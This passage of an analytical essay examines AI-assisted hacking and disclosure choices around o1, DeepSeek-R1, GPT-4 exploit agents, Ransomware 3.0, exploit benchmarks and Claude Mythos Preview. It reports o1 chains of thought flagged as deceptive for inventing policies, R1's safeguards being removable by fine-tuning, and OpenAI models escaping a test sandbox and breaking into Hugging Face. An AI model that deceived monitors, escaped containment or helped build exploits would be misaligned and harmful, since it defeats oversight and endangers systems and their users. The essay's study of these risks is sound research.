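Even so, old methods will remain attractive where they work. Walton told Axios that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT to open-weight models, which require considerable expertise and computing power. A criminal who already makes money with a rented service has little reason to learn to use any of these models.

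### Who gets caught and who gets published

Public cases are an unrepresentative sample of AI-assisted crime. Attackers who hide their traces are less likely to appear among them. Without its developer's mistake, for example, VoidLink would probably still be considered the work of a human team. JadePuffer's agent acted on text that someone had planted for it to find, which suggests that one of its targets was a decoy, and decoys tend to catch people who attack whatever they can reach.

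This makes attackers look less competent than they are, but publication has the opposite effect. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A failed attempt to write a simple virus rarely merits a case study. An invented example shows how the two effects can combine:

| | Skilled attackers | Unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 100 | 900 |
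| Chance of being caught | 5% | 30% |
| Number caught | 5 | 270 |
| Chance that a caught case is published | 80% | 2% |
| Published cases | 4 | About 5 |

In this example, only one in ten attackers is skilled, but skilled attackers account for almost half of the published cases. With other percentages, amateurs could just as easily be overrepresented. The true rates are unknown, so counting each group's published cases can't show which group has gained more from AI.

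Commercial interests also affect the record. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. Arctic Wolf's account of AI-written malware also describes how well the company's own products blocked the samples. Sysdig sells protection for the kind of systems that JadePuffer attacked, and being the first to document a new threat brings publicity. AI developers have mixed motives, because a report of misuse embarrasses them but also advertises the power of their models and their vigilance in finding the problem.

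None of this makes the findings false. Some of the most useful statements go against the interests of the companies that made them, such as Clark's remark that none of JadePuffer's individual techniques was novel or sophisticated. Evidence such as a malware sample also deserves more trust than a company's interpretation of it, because other researchers can examine the sample. They can't check Anthropic's judgment of what a banned user was able to do, since the conversations behind it are private.

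## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: publishing a method for better reasoning

The attackers in these incidents depended on models that developers had chosen to release. OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. It sold access to the model but kept the details of its training method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with another early reasoning model, R1, and published both the model and the method.

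### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics contest, at the first attempt, compared with about 10% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI also disclosed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. It did not disclose the training algorithm, the practice problems or the amount of computation.

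OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes out as text, and showed users only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users partly for safety. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, so OpenAI did not train o1 to keep its reasoning within company policy. The raw text may therefore contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to read. In o1's system card, the safety document for the model, OpenAI (2024) describes an automatic monitor that checked about 100,000 chains of thought from an early version and flagged 0.17% as deceptive. In most of these, the model had made up a company policy or other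 information, such as a reference.

Competitive advantage was a commercial reason for OpenAI's decision. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. Willison, who builds software on language models, was "not at all happy" with the decision, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had disadvantages.

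The monitoring argument would give OpenAI a reason to hide the raw reasoning even if it had no competitors, but it gives no reason to hide the training method. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain why it left the method out, so the most likely explanation is commercial. OpenAI also didn't claim that hiding either one would keep the technique from criminals.

OpenAI considered misuse when it decided whether to release o1. It wrote in the system card that the model's new abilities "could form the basis for dangerous applications". Its rules at the time rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed a release only if the score with safeguards in place was medium or below. Since OpenAI released o1, it must have rated the cybersecurity risk as no higher than medium. But that rating applied to a model running on OpenAI's own servers with its safeguards, and did not cover the risk that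 other people would learn to train such models.

### What DeepSeek published

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain the method in enough detail for other laboratories to try it. An ordinary language model made 16 attempts at each question, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise. A simple program scored each attempt for being correct and for following the required format, and the training algorithm then compared it with the others in its group:

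advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The larger the advantage, the more strongly training favours the attempt. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

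DeepSeek trained this first model, R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1. One stage rewarded harmless answers, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

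| | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Published |
| Training method | A few general statements | Algorithm, scoring rules, stages and many settings |
| Reasoning text | Summary only | Visible in full |
| Smaller versions | o1-mini, through OpenAI only | Several, with published weights |

R1 and o1 had similar results. R1 scored higher on AIME (79.8% against 74.4%) and had a higher rating in programming contests (2029 against 1673), but it scored lower on a set of difficult science questions (71.5% against 77.3%). Each company ran its own tests, so the smaller differences mean little.

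R1 was weaker at the work that matters most for building large programs. Guo and colleagues report that it could not use tools. They also report that it was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's earlier model, because testing long programs was too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. They expected to fix both limitations in later versions. The limitations fit Shanghai AI Lab's results, in which R1 did well on security puzzles but stalled after the first break-in of a longer attack.

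The revised version of their paper, later published in *Nature*, includes a statement on ethics and safety. Guo and colleagues warn there that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning gives such plans "better operational feasibility and executability". The same concern applies to malware, though they don't mention it.

DeepSeek also acknowledges in its revised paper that users can remove a public model's protections by fine-tuning it, or training it further. It rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's, and says the model is much safer with a separate risk control system. But someone who runs the weights on a private machine can leave that system out. R1 had been public for months by the time the revised paper appeared, so DeepSeek could no longer act on the warning by withholding the model. OpenAI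 kept the ability to withdraw its models, and it later added a note to its o1 announcement saying that it had retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its programming interface.

### What four months of secrecy achieved

By not publishing how it trained o1, OpenAI kept a comparable method out of public view for about four months. It probably delayed rival models by less than that, because a rival would have needed time to train a model even with full instructions. DeepSeek's researchers had also described their training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1's release, so they may not have needed much help.

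OpenAI's announcement may have helped rivals more than the missing details would have. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, describes OpenAI as "characteristically quiet about the details" but says outsiders could work out quite a lot from what the company did say. A laboratory that knows an approach works can spend its money on that approach instead of alternatives. It is unknown whether DeepSeek benefited in this way.

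A short delay could still be useful if defenders had a plan for using it, but OpenAI's announcement didn't propose one. Lyptus Research measured how quickly models' hacking ability has grown since 2024. At that rate, the length of the tasks models could manage would grow from one hour to about an hour and 40 minutes during the four-month delay, which is less than one doubling.

Hiding the reasoning text had a clearer effect, because it stopped others from training directly on o1's reasoning. Anyone could copy R1's reasoning, which DeepSeek used to train smaller models, a technique called distillation, and which others soon collected into public datasets. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) names two of these datasets and compares eight open reasoning models, each with about 1% as many parameters as R1. DeepSeek's own distilled model scored 45.6% on AIME problems, while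 three from other developers scored between 62.9% and 74.7%. The best of these roughly matched o1's original score, though possibly on a different selection of problems.

How well this copying worked depended on the model's size. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained three small models on a public set of worked reasoning examples and asked them to repair faulty Python code. The two smallest did worse than models that answered directly, and often got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers then tried a method in which the model edits the code one line or word at a time and receives the test results after each change.

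| Model size | Direct answer | Trained on written reasoning | Trained to edit and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.3% | 0.15% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 6.9% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| 8 billion | 33.4% | 23.3% | 21.7% |

The new method helped the two smallest models but not the largest. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor, so a university group or a determined hobbyist could do this kind of research. Once DeepSeek had published its method, OpenAI's secrecy could no longer keep the general technique scarce, though it still protected o1's own reasoning. According to *What Is Reasoning*, an essay from August 2026, companies still usually hide the reasoning of closed models, while open-weight models reveal theirs.

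### The NeurIPS question about harm

Many improvements to reasoning come from ordinary research papers, whose authors also decide what to release, usually without a system card or a safety team. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors state, as part of a checklist, whether their paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a reason.

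The guidelines recognise that much research is not tied to a particular application, but if there is a "direct path to any negative applications", authors should point it out. For example, they can legitimately point out that better generative models could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but need not point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. Authors should also consider harm from correct use, wrong results and deliberate misuse, and may discuss remedies such as restricted release or monitoring.

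The guidelines don't mention reasoning, and a reasoning method resembles both of their examples. Like the first, it improves what a generative model can produce, but like the second, it is a general training technique, which works on any question with a checkable answer. A sensible test is how much other people would still have to do before they could cause harm. Someone with R1's weights need only run the model and get past its refusals, while someone with only the training algorithm would have to find a suitable model, collect problems, pay for the computation and train the model successfully.

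By this test, the algorithm is exempt but the weights aren't. Methods that make models better at programming fall in between. A direct path to harm is easier to see if the paper shows that its method improves code, as Rainone and colleagues' does, than if it reports only mathematics scores. Even then, authors can satisfy the checklist by discussing the harm, without keeping the method secret.

### What authors write

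None of the following statements comes close to the analysis in OpenAI's Codex paper, but they differ in useful ways.

In an appendix, Rainone and colleagues argue that most serious risks come from the most powerful models and their spread. They conclude that their work on small models adds little risk, except perhaps by spreading capabilities, and hope that wider access to AI will do enough good to offset this. The low scores support the claim of little added risk, since a model that repairs 14% of faulty programs is little use to a criminal who can get a better one. But the exception needs more discussion than they give it, because spreading abilities to people who lacked them lowers the barrier to entry. They also offer no evidence that the benefits would offset the risk.

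Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, combine the weights of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary one to get shorter answers. With models of 7 billion parameters, the average answer shrank from 3,244 tokens to 1,247, so the same number of tokens could produce about 2.6 times as many answers, and accuracy rose slightly. Asked about societal impact, they answer "no" and explain that the paper doesn't discuss how more efficient reasoning could "inadvertently lower the barrier to misuse". The explanation then reads like a reviewer's comment, encouraging "authors" to add a section on this, which the published paper lacks.

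Yu and colleagues give deceptive or harmful content as their example of misuse, but the mechanism could also apply to malware. Elsewhere in the checklist, they say that the method adds no abilities beyond those of the original models. Even if that is true, misuse can become cheaper, which matters because money is part of the barrier. In the harm formula, a lower price would mainly increase the number of attempts.

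Yang and colleagues answer "not applicable" to the checklist's question about societal impact. Their reason, that "there is no societal impact of the work performed", repeats the checklist's definition of that answer word for word. Yet they propose a way to improve a model's reasoning, by extending the length of text it can handle before training it to reason. In their main demonstration, this method raised an AIME score from 15% to 28%, and they urge designers of future models to prioritize the capacity to handle long text. If designers follow that advice, the work will have an impact. A more defensible answer would have been that the work has no direct path to a harmful application.

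Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) handle the problem better in a fourth paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, because they describe where their field is heading without exaggerating their own part in it. They study models that reason by passing information through the same layers repeatedly, without writing out their steps. They call their paper's impact minor because it introduces no new model or technique. But they warn that their field has a "clear negative outcome that must be avoided", since people lose the ability to read and control a model's reasoning when it is no longer written as text. That would also defeat the monitoring for which OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, although the warning concerns oversight and not malware.

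### Should general improvements be exempt?

The main argument for the exemption is that no author can trace every use of a general method. A way to make models check their work could help a tax adviser, a medical researcher and a malware writer, and its inventor has no special knowledge of any of these uses. If every such paper had to list possible harms, many authors would write the same paragraph and readers would learn to skip it. Yu and colleagues' remark about misuse would fit almost any paper that makes models cheaper. Withholding a method would also achieve little if another group were about to publish a similar one, as happened within months of o1. Defenders use the same improvements too, though this doesn't show that they gain more than attackers.

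The main argument against it is that small improvements add up. In the earlier example, a model gets 95% of the steps right in a 20-step program. Suppose ten research groups each publish a method that removes 15% of the remaining errors.

| Methods applied | Errors per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| One | 4.25% | 42% |
| Ten | About 1% | 82% |

Each group could truthfully report that its method alone raised success by only six percentage points. Together, the methods turned a model that usually failed into one that usually succeeded. Real methods overlap, so their gains won't add up this neatly, but the AI Security Institute's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress suggests that their combined effect matters.

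Both arguments can be right, because the first is about what an individual author can predict and the second is about the methods' combined effect. A developer can measure that effect once it combines the methods in one model and tests it, so the developer is the right party to judge the risk of misuse and should do so before release. OpenAI's rules required this for o1, but DeepSeek's ethics statement came too late to affect the release of R1's weights.

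Authors could still help by saying which weakness their method reduces. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models often fail by repeating themselves or misremembering something from earlier in a long text, and they suggest that a greater capacity for long text helps. Models in Shanghai AI Lab's tests had failed at long attacks partly because they lost track of the goal. Without guessing who would use their work, Yang and colleagues could have said that the recipe might help with such tasks, which would have given security testers something specific to check.

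## Academic papers that demonstrate attacks

An author who publishes a general reasoning method can fairly say that others would have to do a lot of work before it harmed anyone. Researchers who show that a model can attack a computer have already done some of that work. If they publish everything, they may help attackers, but if they publish only the result, nobody else can check it.

### GPT-2 and the analogy with software flaws

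AI researchers had a prominent argument about such choices in 2019, after OpenAI announced the text-writing model GPT-2 in February but released only its smallest version. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It published four sizes over nine months and found little evidence of misuse during that period. A staged release can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access to a hosted version.

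OpenAI called its approach to releasing GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The idea came from computer security, where researchers who find a vulnerability often tell the software maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them objected that software makers often get only about a month's notice, while OpenAI was holding its model back for several months.

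Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons from software apply to AI research at all. Their framework covers these factors:

| Factor | Publication favours attackers if | Publication favours defenders if |
|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | Only defenders would have it anyway | Only attackers would have it anyway |
| Ability to use the research | It contains all that an attack needs | An attack needs much more money and expertise |
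| People working on a defence | Few respond to the warning | Many respond |
| Available solutions | None works, or attackers can evade them | A small change removes the weakness |
| Spreading the solution | Many people must change their habits | One company can update everyone |

People gain most from a publication if they are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, while novices gain more from working code and other ready-made material that they could never have produced.

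Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. But AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI-made content helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it.

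This reasoning applies less well to AI that attacks software, because the software's maker can patch each flaw an agent exploits. But people may learn from a paper on such an agent how to build something that works on many flaws, including ones nobody has found yet, and no single patch can prevent that. The disclosure norm for software therefore suits the individual vulnerabilities in a paper better than it suits the agent.

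### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested agents on publicly known flaws that many computer owners might not have patched. They reproduced 15 such flaws in open-source software on isolated machines. With the public descriptions of the flaws, a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries, and a single try succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. Agents using nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

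With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 87% success rate would run from about 62% to 96% even if Fang and colleagues had chosen the flaws at random. The sample wasn't random, because they left out flaws they couldn't reproduce. GPT-4's success probably didn't depend on having seen the flaws in training, since it exploited nine of the 11 published after its training data ended. Two conventional security scanners also scored zero, but the researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws, which weakens the comparison.

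Fang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they told OpenAI about the findings before publication and that the company asked them not to release their prompts publicly. They agreed, and offered the prompts on request. They still published the list of flaws, the kinds of tools the agent had and its length, which was only 91 lines of code. A competent programmer could have built a similar agent but would have had to write the missing prompt, which was about 1,000 tokens long.

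A Google DeepMind study from the same period tested an agent that seemed to do much worse than the one Fang and colleagues built. They write that the difference is hard to understand because DeepMind had not released the details of its agent, but they suspect that the prompt explains most of it. If prompts matter that much, readers can't tell how much of the 87% came from GPT-4 and how much came from the prompt, which Fang and colleagues withheld.

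Withholding prompts also became less useful as models improved. In a hypothetical case, 250 people want to use an agent for an attack. Fifty can write a good enough prompt, and the other 200 would need someone else's. Withholding the prompt stops those 200. If a later model needs only a plain request, all 250 can proceed whether or not anyone publishes a prompt. In RAND's 2026 repeat, agents succeeded with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, which suggests that this has largely happened for attacks of moderate difficulty.

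### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

*Ransomware 3.0*, by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University (2025), describes a prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack on a computer that is already infected. The program contains instructions in ordinary language, and an open-weight model writes the malicious code during the attack. A full run would have cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5.

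In late August 2025, the security company ESET found copies of the program on VirusTotal, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET said the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work and that the company had not seen it in a real attack. ESET did not know that the university's researchers had uploaded it during testing, without marking it as academic work. The researchers contacted ESET, which corrected its announcement in early September.

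Raz and colleagues say they never deployed the malware outside controlled test environments and that "no usable ransomware samples were released". The upload to VirusTotal makes the second statement debatable. However, the prototype could not infect a computer, spread through a network or gain wider privileges, so a criminal would have had to add a lot to use it. VirusTotal also mostly limits downloads to security companies and other paying customers, so the upload probably reached more defenders than attackers.

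The paper includes some of the prompts, examples of the code that the model wrote and a sample ransom note. These may help defenders a little, because a scanner could look for the prompts. They stay the same within a given copy of the program, whereas the generated code differed on every run. But an attacker could reword the prompts, and the paper's main defensive advice doesn't depend on them. Raz and colleagues suggest planting decoy files, watching access to sensitive files and controlling which AI services a computer can contact.

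Raz and colleagues also write that people with no expertise in malware could use this approach to run a whole campaign. They didn't test this claim with novices, and they had built the surrounding program themselves. The smaller of the two models they tested implemented the encryption correctly in only one of eight successful runs. An expert could correct for most of the errors when decrypting the files, but a novice might permanently lose the victim's data, as JadePuffer's operator did.

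### What benchmark makers publish

By 2026, many demonstrations were benchmarks, which other researchers need to be able to run. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel, and gave agents two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers switched standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Claude Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

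Wang and colleagues used only vulnerabilities that already had patches. They promise to withhold the details of any new one an agent finds until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. Agents might find new ones because they often used a different flaw from the one they were given, as in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Some of these flaws, however, were probably known problems in old software.

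Other projects withhold different things. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) test how far models get in exploiting 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. *MobileCybench* (2026) covers phone apps, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses vulnerabilities that are not public. OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench* is a dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data.

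| Project | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley | Code, test environments and transcripts from publicly available models | Transcripts from Mythos Preview |
| *MobileCybench* | Test software, 13 apps, 495 automatic checks and five flaws that were already public | The agents' exploits and logs, and flaws still awaiting a fix |
| *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* | Anonymised outcomes and combined analyses | Targets, exploit instructions, patches and full records of the runs |
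| OpenCyberRange | The dataset, for people whose applications it approves | The dataset, from everyone else |

The *MobileCybench* team gives the clearest reason for withholding material. Its exploits, logs and unfixed flaws "would give an attacker a working exploit" against the app versions it tested. The team found 23 previously unreported flaws, told the apps' maintainers about all of them, and plans to add the withheld ones to the benchmark as fixes come out. Coordinated disclosure works well here because each flaw has someone who can fix it, and the researchers can publish the details once it is fixed.

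Lee and Brumley's decision to leave out the Mythos Preview transcripts is easy to defend, because they contain nearly all the working exploits. With V8's normal defences on, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the public models did so on only one. But the decision is harder to check, because the paper's appendix on shared materials, which should justify such omissions, still contains only the template's instructions. Accounts of the testing also conflict. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

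Even if its exploits are withheld, a benchmark can be used to train models. An exploit benchmark supplies hard problems and an automatic checker, two of the things that DeepSeek's training method needs. Lee and Brumley present the consistency of their automatic scoring as an advantage for reinforcement learning. Someone with enough computing power could use such a benchmark to make an open-weight model better at writing exploits without seeing a published one. OpenCyberRange forbids users to train models on its data or share the data, but compliance depends largely on their honesty once they have downloaded it.

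Running a benchmark can be dangerous too. The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test on ExploitGym, and that this escape led to an accidental break-in at Hugging Face.

### Is a delay worth the loss of detail?

A demonstration is most valuable as a warning when defenders don't yet know about the danger. In 2024, it was news that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws while nine other models could not. By late 2026, few security teams needed another demonstration that agents can do this. They could still use measurements of which defences work and how quickly models are improving, but these are useful only if other people can trust them.

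Cheng and colleagues argue for high-quality public benchmarks on the grounds that misjudging models has worse consequences as they improve. They released the data and test software for SCONE-bench, which measures attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Other researchers do build on such work. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) used ExploitBench's code, six months after ExploitBench appeared, to look for abilities that a test can miss if it ends when the agent stops on its own. The researchers acknowledge that methods for drawing out such abilities could also help attackers, and they did not release the exploits their agents wrote.

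The case for withholding exploits depends on what happens during the delay. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. After that, an attacker could ask a model for a new exploit instead of looking for a published one. That is plenty of time to update a browser that installs its own patches, but the delay does little to protect a hospital device that nobody updates. Withholding an agent's prompt also gives defenders some time, but they have no specific fix to complete before that time runs out.

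Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that withholding a result achieves little if another group is about to publish the same thing. They reason that if every group used this argument, the field would publish everything. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

A sensible rule for research on software attacks would be to publish the results and the test environment, report new flaws to the people who can fix them, and withhold exploits at least until most users have installed the patches. Other researchers could then check a result by rerunning the test. Most researchers could not have checked Mythos Preview's scores this way in May 2026, because they had no access to the model. In such cases, the developer or the benchmark's makers could show the transcripts privately to independent reviewers, who could confirm the result without publishing the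 exploits.

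## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the start. On 7 April 2026, it announced that selected software makers and security teams would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and that it had no plans to offer the model to everyone else.

### From two exploits to 181

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say the model's skill at writing exploits was a main reason for restricting its release. They worried most that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

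In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. They asked both models to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage a successful exploit can do, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

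In another test, the models looked for ways to crash about 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded each crash from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws but could not exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

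Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote bears directly on whether AI lowers the barrier to entry, but it includes no count of failures and no comparison group. Engineers at an AI company also know far more about software than RAND's novices did.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is close to claiming that better reasoning makes a model better at hacking. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security exercises among the ordinary programming tasks used in training. But if Anthropic is right, leaving out security training won't prevent these abilities, and any rival that builds a good enough programming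 model will produce them too.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to scan their own software and open-source projects. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

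Anthropic argues for giving defenders a head start because it expects other developers to have similar models soon. Carlini and colleagues think defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing software. The danger is that during the transition, attackers could get a powerful model before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find. Giving defenders the model first lets them start fixing those flaws.

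Willison (2026) accepted this case for restricting access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He had objected in 2024 when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

The argument depends on several steps all going well, and moderate shortfalls at each step can combine into a large one. For example, if defenders find 60% of the flaws attackers would later find, maintainers fix half of those in time, and 80% of computers receive the fixes, the head start removes only 24% of the danger (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8).

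Releasing many patches protects people who install them quickly, but it also creates a risk for everyone else, because an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned one known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000.

### Ten thousand flaws and a queue

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these the partners had confirmed or fixed. According to the update, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

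Full figures exist only for Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May, the counts for high- and critical-severity flaws were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include unchecked findings because some maintainers asked to receive them right away. Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

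The backlog of unpatched flaws has grown. Openwall (2026), a security website, preserves the figures for flaws of all severities on 22 May: 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, it sent about 21 reports a day while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

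These calculations probably overstate the danger somewhat. Anthropic may not notice every patch, and it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also decline to fix some real flaws, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic says that customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. That is over three times the open-source total for the period to November. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to verify a stranger's report and then write and release the fix. They were mainly short of labour, which a better model for finding flaws doesn't supply.

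The severity of the flaws is also in doubt. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In May, people confirmed 62% of the flaws rated high or critical as both real and that serious. By September, the software's own maintainers had also rated many of the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings with Claude's and found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The samples differ, and maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own work, but the model's ratings still seem too high.

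### Proving knowledge without revealing it

In April, over 99% of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. It followed coordinated disclosure and promised to publish the details of the flaws in its April announcement within 135 days of reporting them. To show that it was not inventing the unpublished findings, it used cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed and dated envelopes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the procedure it now follows:

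1. Anthropic writes each finding into a file with a fixed layout, including the name of the software, a description of the flaw and the technical details.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a string of 128 characters, called a hash. It publishes only the hash.
3. It reports the flaw to the maintainers and waits.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the original file.
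5. Anyone can run that file through the same formula. If the result matches the published hash, the file is the one to which Anthropic committed.

The method works because changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to create a second file with the same hash. An outsider could test a guess by hashing it, but the guess would have to match a long technical report exactly.

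A match proves only that Anthropic had the file. The file's contents could be false, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could even be empty. A dishonest company could also publish hashes for thousands of doubtful findings and reveal only the good ones. To guard against this, Anthropic never removes a hash from its public ledger and marks any it withdraws. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

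The commitment dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public. A sceptic can rely only on the later date. Garrity points out that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, both times in bulk. Precise dates matter when several people find the same flaw. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, reports that another firm, Aisle, had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before they heard from Anthropic.

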